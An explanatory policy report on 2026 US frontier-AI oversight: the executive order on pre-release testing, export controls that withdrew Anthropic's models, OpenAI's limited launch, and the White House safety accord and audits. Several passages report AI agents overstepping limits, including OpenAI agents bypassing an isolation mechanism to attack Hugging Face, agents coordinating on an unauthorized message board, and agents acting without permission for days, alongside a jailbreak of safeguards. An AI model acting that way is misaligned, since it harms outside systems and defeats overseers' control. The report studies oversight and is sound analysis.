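No federal statute requires an American company to get permission before releasing a frontier model. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just launched, and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own. The president had just signed an order on testing unreleased models. The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

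### The order that Trump postponed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these partners were to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

The White House had opposed AI regulation, but by early May its officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for oversight. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Others had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press.

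Companies saw a draft order on 19 May that would have let them submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. Press accounts disagree about the timing, which would matter to a company planning a launch. Fortune (2026) reported a window of up to 90 days, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at least 90.

On 21 May the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI had supported it.

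Trump signed a revised version twelve days later, on 2 June, with a review period of up to 30 days. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)).

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Most of the order concerns defending computer networks. For example, it sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate repairs to software flaws. Section 3 deals with frontier models. The full text of the order is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

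Section 3(a) requires agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency and, where appropriate, other defence officials. CAISI had been testing unreleased models since 2024, but the order gives it no guaranteed say in which models are covered. The agencies must consult its parent body, NIST, on section 3 as a whole, but the order does not name NIST among those the NSA director consults about the threshold.

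The definition also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet it.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early, and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners".

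Many press summaries changed that last phrase. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) both described companies sharing models before releasing them to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the phrase correctly.

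Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, two months before it first put a model of that class on general release on 9 June. If the order had existed then, a 30-day review before the partner release would have begun around 8 March, three months before the general release. But 30 days is the maximum under the order, which, like the Bletchley testing statement, sets no minimum.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, but they can still use powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Tech Policy Press therefore overstated the clause when it wrote that the text "explicitly forbids" such a system. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government,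 so a company that thought it faced a licensing requirement in practice could not sue under section 3(c).

The Commerce Department used one of those other laws ten days later.

### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

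*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, warned the White House on 11 June that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily.

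They failed, and at 5:21 pm on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

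Sacks and Anthropic give very different accounts of what Amazon's researchers found. According to Sacks, as relayed in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the researchers had shown a way past the safeguards that would give people a working "cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic also reports that when it repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

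Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". One possible explanation is that officials feared the model itself more than the gap Amazon had found. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Repairing Fable's safeguards would not have addressed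 that concern.

### How export controls removed a model from use

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting sensitive technology. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

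Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two new steps Commerce took to apply this to a chatbot. First, Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item, whereas earlier rules had gone no further than model weights. Second, it treated a user's remote access to the model as a "release" of that item. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the licence requirement also applied to foreign users in America.

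At no point did this procedure require Commerce to test the model, apply a danger threshold or find that the safeguards were inadequate.

The second step has the weaker legal basis. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

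Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would be enough, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it.

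The letter's other ground was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in the world. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. Some of a model's answers about hacking might qualify, but the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

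Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or go to court. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters need no such review. The 2018 act also exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A lawsuit would therefore have to rely mainly on claims that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

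Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond the 2018 act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to stop, and there seems to have been no ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export.

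### The terms of Anthropic's return

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to general release the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside the evaluators. It also promised to warn officials about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for joint research.

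Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists Anthropic's commitments only in general terms and reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks them. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. It would be misleading to call the commitments voluntary, because Anthropic could lose its best models again if it breaks them.

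### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

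OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to about 20 companies that the government had approved. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer. The company accepted the government's request as a "short-term step" but objected to the approval process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks.

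CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the U.S. but did not describe them. He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

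This is probably the closest a developer has publicly come to holding back a frontier model until it had the result of a government test. But officials asked for the delay before CAISI had finished testing, so the delay does not show that CAISI had found a problem. As long as the changes stay private, outsiders can't tell whether those 13 days made the model safer.

### The unpublished framework

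The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. The next day it told companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that it would not publish the framework. Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

Officials showed companies the final text but did not let them scan or photograph it, so those trying to follow it are essentially working from memory (Axios, *Scoop*, September 2026). Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings, as reported in an Axios *Scoop* of 4 August 2026.

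| Question | The order's text | What people briefed on the framework described | Still not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks | The threshold, and what "state-of-the-art" means |
| Who reviews them? | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Officials from several parts of government | Who runs the tests, and CAISI's part in them |
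| For how long? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a nearly finished model | Whether there is a minimum |
| How does the government protect a model? | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property rules | Secure storage, limits on employees' access, detailed logs | The full terms |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The government and the developer choose them together | No list | Their names, and whether foreign governments qualify |
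| What follows a bad result? | No provision | Nothing reported | Whether officials would ask for a delay |

The preference for nearly finished models is sensible, because the British and American institutes had trouble with an early version of o1 in 2024.

The framework exempts open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. It therefore does not cover the Chinese models that were close behind the best closed ones at hacking. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models, since it depends on companies volunteering. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open models.

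In May it was unclear whether a company that had given a model to the American government could also let an allied government, such as Britain's, test it before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unresolved in October. UK AISI tested two of OpenAI's Astra models before their public release that autumn, so the framework evidently does not prohibit all such testing, but OpenAI may have needed American consent.

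There is a plausible reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules on confidentiality or on who may take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling". Secrecy may also weaken the programme, because companies that have not seen the framework may be reluctant to volunteer, a worry that Semafor reported from the industry.

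### Licensing without a law?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues from the left that the government's steps together created such a system, though it concedes that no single step did. Once the government had taken Anthropic's models off the market, every other developer knew what could happen if it refused a request, so OpenAI was hardly free to decline the one it received two weeks later.

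The best evidence for this argument is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The centre, a think tank close to the Democrats, mainly worries about abuse. It argues that without public rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

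Critics on the right describe the system in much the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "de facto involuntary licensing" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence. With a published standard, even a strict one, a company would at least know what to build. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argued that the letter to Anthropic imposed the preclearance that the order had disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary framework.

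Defenders of the intervention have a strong argument that the government needed to act quickly. If a publicly available model could help unskilled people attack computer networks, each extra day would matter, and Congress had passed no law designed for the situation. According to Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's "recklessness".

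Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The urgency argument could justify a halt of a few days while experts checked Amazon's finding, even if the finding turned out to be minor, but it does not justify 18 days if weaker models already on sale could do the same things, as Anthropic's tests indicate. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has given the public little evidence against its results.

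The administration's motives are harder to judge because of its quarrel with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. However, the request to OpenAI suggests officials were also worried about the models themselves. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but Anthropic had also received a request before its order.

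Others hold that the order gives the government no licensing power. Just Security published an argument that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, also published by Just Security, treats section 3(c) as the order's most important clause because it rules out an FDA-style regulator for AI.

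Under the order, a company can decline the review without breaking any rule, and officials cannot cite the order as authority to hold a model back. But Commerce did not rely on the order in June, and no court stopped the department before Anthropic agreed to terms. A company can rarely wait for a court ruling while its best model is off the market.

The critics' description therefore fits June and July better than the White House's. For a few weeks, two leading developers could not sell their best models widely until officials were satisfied. The public cannot tell whether the same has been true of every covered model since August, because the government has kept relevant facts secret, such as whether any company has declined a review and what happened to any that did.

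The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls Washington's initial intentions justifiable but worries about the leverage that pre-release vetting would give the executive branch. It argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. The first might be reasonable safety measures, but later ones could concern what a model is allowed to say, and the institute cites the Chinese government's veto over AI products as an example of where this could lead. Neither publishing the framework nor passing a statute would remove that leverage, although narrow grounds for refusal and quick appeals would limit it. Without any vetting, however, the government would learn of some dangers only after release, when its main options are emergency measures like the letter of 12 June.

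## The White House accord, the blocked bills and private auditors, September to December 2026

By August 2026 the American government had shown that it could take a model off the market, and it could examine a new one before release if the developer volunteered. But it had no regular way to check how companies controlled models they were still training and testing. This became more urgent after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, in which six companies promised to police themselves.

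### The four layers

The Accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX in December. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024.

Most of the wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits:

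1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of the controls.
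4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord uses "should", a weak word for a commitment, although some press reports wrote that it "mandates" the layers. But the signatories wrote at the end that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. The Accord is therefore best read as advice to the whole industry and a promise by six companies.

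There is no penalty for breaking the promise. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). None of the four layers lets an official examine a model or a company's controls. The auditor reports to the board committee and has no duty to publish.

The auditor's task is also narrow. According to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company sets its monitor to read one in every hundred records of what its agents do. If the monitor reliably does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended, even if the company ought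 to be reading every record.

The fourth layer may be the most useful. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team that reports only to those executives can do little if they dismiss its warnings, but one that also reports to independent directors might be able to do more. This protection is weaker where one person controls the company, as at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the directors.

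### What changed since Seoul

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the Accord adds to those promises without replacing them.

| Subject | Seoul commitments (2024) | The Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, later 20, from several countries | Six American companies |
| Written framework | Publish one | Not mentioned |
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
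| Promise to stop | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | None; fix any problems found |
| Outside assessment | Consider it "as appropriate" | Use an independent auditor or evaluator |
| Internal accountability | Assign people and resources | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| Government's part | Possible evaluator; may receive details withheld from the public | None |
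| Public reporting | Report on how the company carries out the commitments | None |
| Deadline | The Paris summit | None until December |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Accord is firmer on outside assessment than the Seoul commitments. A company could meet those commitments by stating that no outsider was involved, but a company that signed the Accord needs an auditor or evaluator. The Accord also covers models during training, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

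But the Accord does not restore the promise to stop, which several signatories had already weakened in their own frameworks. An auditor who finds that the controls have failed can tell the board, but the board can still release the model without breaking the Accord.

It is uncertain how much the signatories had to change. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that they already followed several of the practices and that existing guardrails had not always worked. The model that attacked Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. So for companies with established safety teams, the accord mainly adds an outside check.

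### The bills that would have gone further

The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

That same day, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked a stronger proposal from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board, required access to models 45 days before release and set deadlines for reporting incidents. Warner was trying to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent by objecting.

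Forty-five days would have been enough for an evaluator to complete the deepest level of testing that UK AISI described in 2024. By comparison, the federal review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, and UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days in November.

The 45-day waiting period would also have put companies with finished models somewhat behind rivals outside American law. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which is growth of about 24% in 45 days. A company could reduce this disadvantage by submitting a nearly finished version, but evaluators would then risk testing a different model from the one the public gets, as they did with o1.

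Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Kill Switch bill, which also failed to become law. A compulsory shutdown mechanism, which SB 1047 had also included, would help most when a developer knows that something has gone wrong. In UK AISI's own incident in July, staff stopped the tests within an hour of noticing the problem, but the agents had been acting without permission for three days, so better monitoring could have saved much more time than a faster off switch.

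Other federal proposals were narrower. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI's existing role into law, and a bill that passed the House in January would extend export controls to remote access. The White House, by contrast, wanted Congress to override state laws on AI development. On the day of the signing, Trump also called on Congress to write the term "Super Intelligence" into law.

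Opponents of binding rules gave several reasons. Cruz had argued for years that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China, and in 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. Duball reports these remarks in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

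Johnson's point is a good argument against writing technical tests into a statute, but a weaker one against Warner's bill, because a duty to provide access 45 days before release does not depend on what models can do that year. Trump's argument is hard to reconcile with the Accord, since its third layer relies on outsiders having access to the models. CAISI and UK AISI had also had such access for more than two years.

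Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Liability is already developing without Congress, as OpenAI faces both a class action over the Hugging Face attack and California's suit. If California's claim about misleading safety promises succeeds, the Accord could turn out to be legally as well as morally binding.

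Public opinion probably favoured the critics. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports both the poll and a $25 million donation that Brockman and his wife made in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that the Accord was a favour, but it makes it harder to trust a government that relies on the industry's own assurances about safety.

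### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third is closest to the Accord and includes the loss-of-control risks that CAISI's remit does not mention.

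The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and they agreed to dates for the first time:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

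The White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, makes the Accord easier to check, because outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor. But the dates are for setup, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that none of them requires an auditor to finish an assessment.

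The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for them to check. The first board meetings are due by the same day as the standards, so directors may have little to review except plans. Some auditors may help write the standards they later assess.

### Could the industry regulate itself?

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Either arrangement could become a self-regulatory body, through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members.

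The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. The industry funds it, but most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Clayton oversaw FINRA as the commission's chair from 2017 to 2020.

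A similar body for AI could update its rules much faster than Congress and draw on the companies' expertise. But FINRA works because brokers can't stay in business without membership, whereas a developer could leave the Accord and continue selling its models. Without compulsory membership and a public agency above it, a self-regulatory body for AI would mostly let companies agree on standards that suit them.

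### CAISI's part

The Accord gives CAISI no task. The officials Stan lists at the December meeting were Clayton, the task force's three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, so CAISI seems to have had no representative there.

CAISI's testing agreements continue separately and cover a different group of companies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI have signed the Accord and agreed to let CAISI test their models. Meta and Nvidia have promised to hire an auditor but have no announced agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord.

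The centre's obvious role would be to write the standards that auditors apply. NIST, its parent body, has long experience of writing standards, and CAISI's draft guidance on uplift studies already covers one of the harder kinds of test. But the standards due in January are each company's own "minimum internal standards", and nothing announced so far requires companies to base them on CAISI's work.

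### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had already brought in outsiders before the December meeting. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to its own employees'. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire develop ways of understanding how models work.

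| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Depends on the scope each agreed with OpenAI | Models, often before release and with safeguards reduced |
| Who decides to publish | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor | The institute and its government |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request a delay | Depends on agreements that are mostly unpublished |
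| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

People with this kind of access can discover things that a government test cannot show. UK AISI usually receives a model for a limited period and learns what that version does. Someone working inside the company could also find out whether staff followed the safety framework, how managers responded to a warning, and what models do on internal projects that outsiders never see. Most scorecards of the voluntary commitments had to rely on what companies published, so such access could fill a large gap in the evidence.

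The right to publish is also an advance, since none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 promised it. Anthropic has now given up its veto, at least for METR, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's power to remove confidential information is harder to assess, because a company can regard almost any embarrassing internal fact as confidential. Readers could judge a report better if it stated how much the company had removed and on what subject.

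Funding creates a different kind of dependence. Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI. METR has traditionally relied on donations and refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. An auditor hired by a company under the Accord would normally rely on fees, and would have to consider whether a harsh report might lose it next year's contract.

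The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI could reasonably argue that these arrangements already satisfy its third layer. If the White House agrees, the December deadline will matter more to Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

### More examiners, or friendlier ones?

Private evaluators add capacity that governments badly need, especially in the United States, where CAISI is small. METR had also shown that an outside group could investigate quickly and publish uncomfortable findings. In August it reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

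Private groups are also harder for a government to silence. The Trump administration could pause CAISI's reports because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but it has no such authority over METR. Having both public and private evaluators is therefore safer than having only one kind, because one person is unlikely to be able to stop both.

However, a company chooses its private evaluator and can choose a different one next time. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is fair regarding access, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, who work for a regulator that can order changes. METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act on it. Private evaluators also normally lack the secret intelligence about attackers that makes a government test valuable.

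The Accord does little to prevent a company from hiring the firm that helped design its controls, or from keeping the largest risks outside the scope and presenting a favourable report as a general endorsement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the omissions are plain from the Accord's text.

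Accountants and technology firms have begun to develop standards that could help. Deutscher mentions an AI audit framework that the start-up AIUC developed with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large businesses. The American accountants' professional body now offers a product with AIUC that includes quarterly testing of AI agents. The product is designed to reassure businesses that buy AI agents, so it may not show whether a frontier model will attack outside systems during training.

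Good evidence from another industry shows that audit results are distorted when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

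AI companies could copy much of this without a new law, for example by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. With AI models, two competent evaluators can get different scores from the same model, and the Accord sets no limit to compare those scores with.
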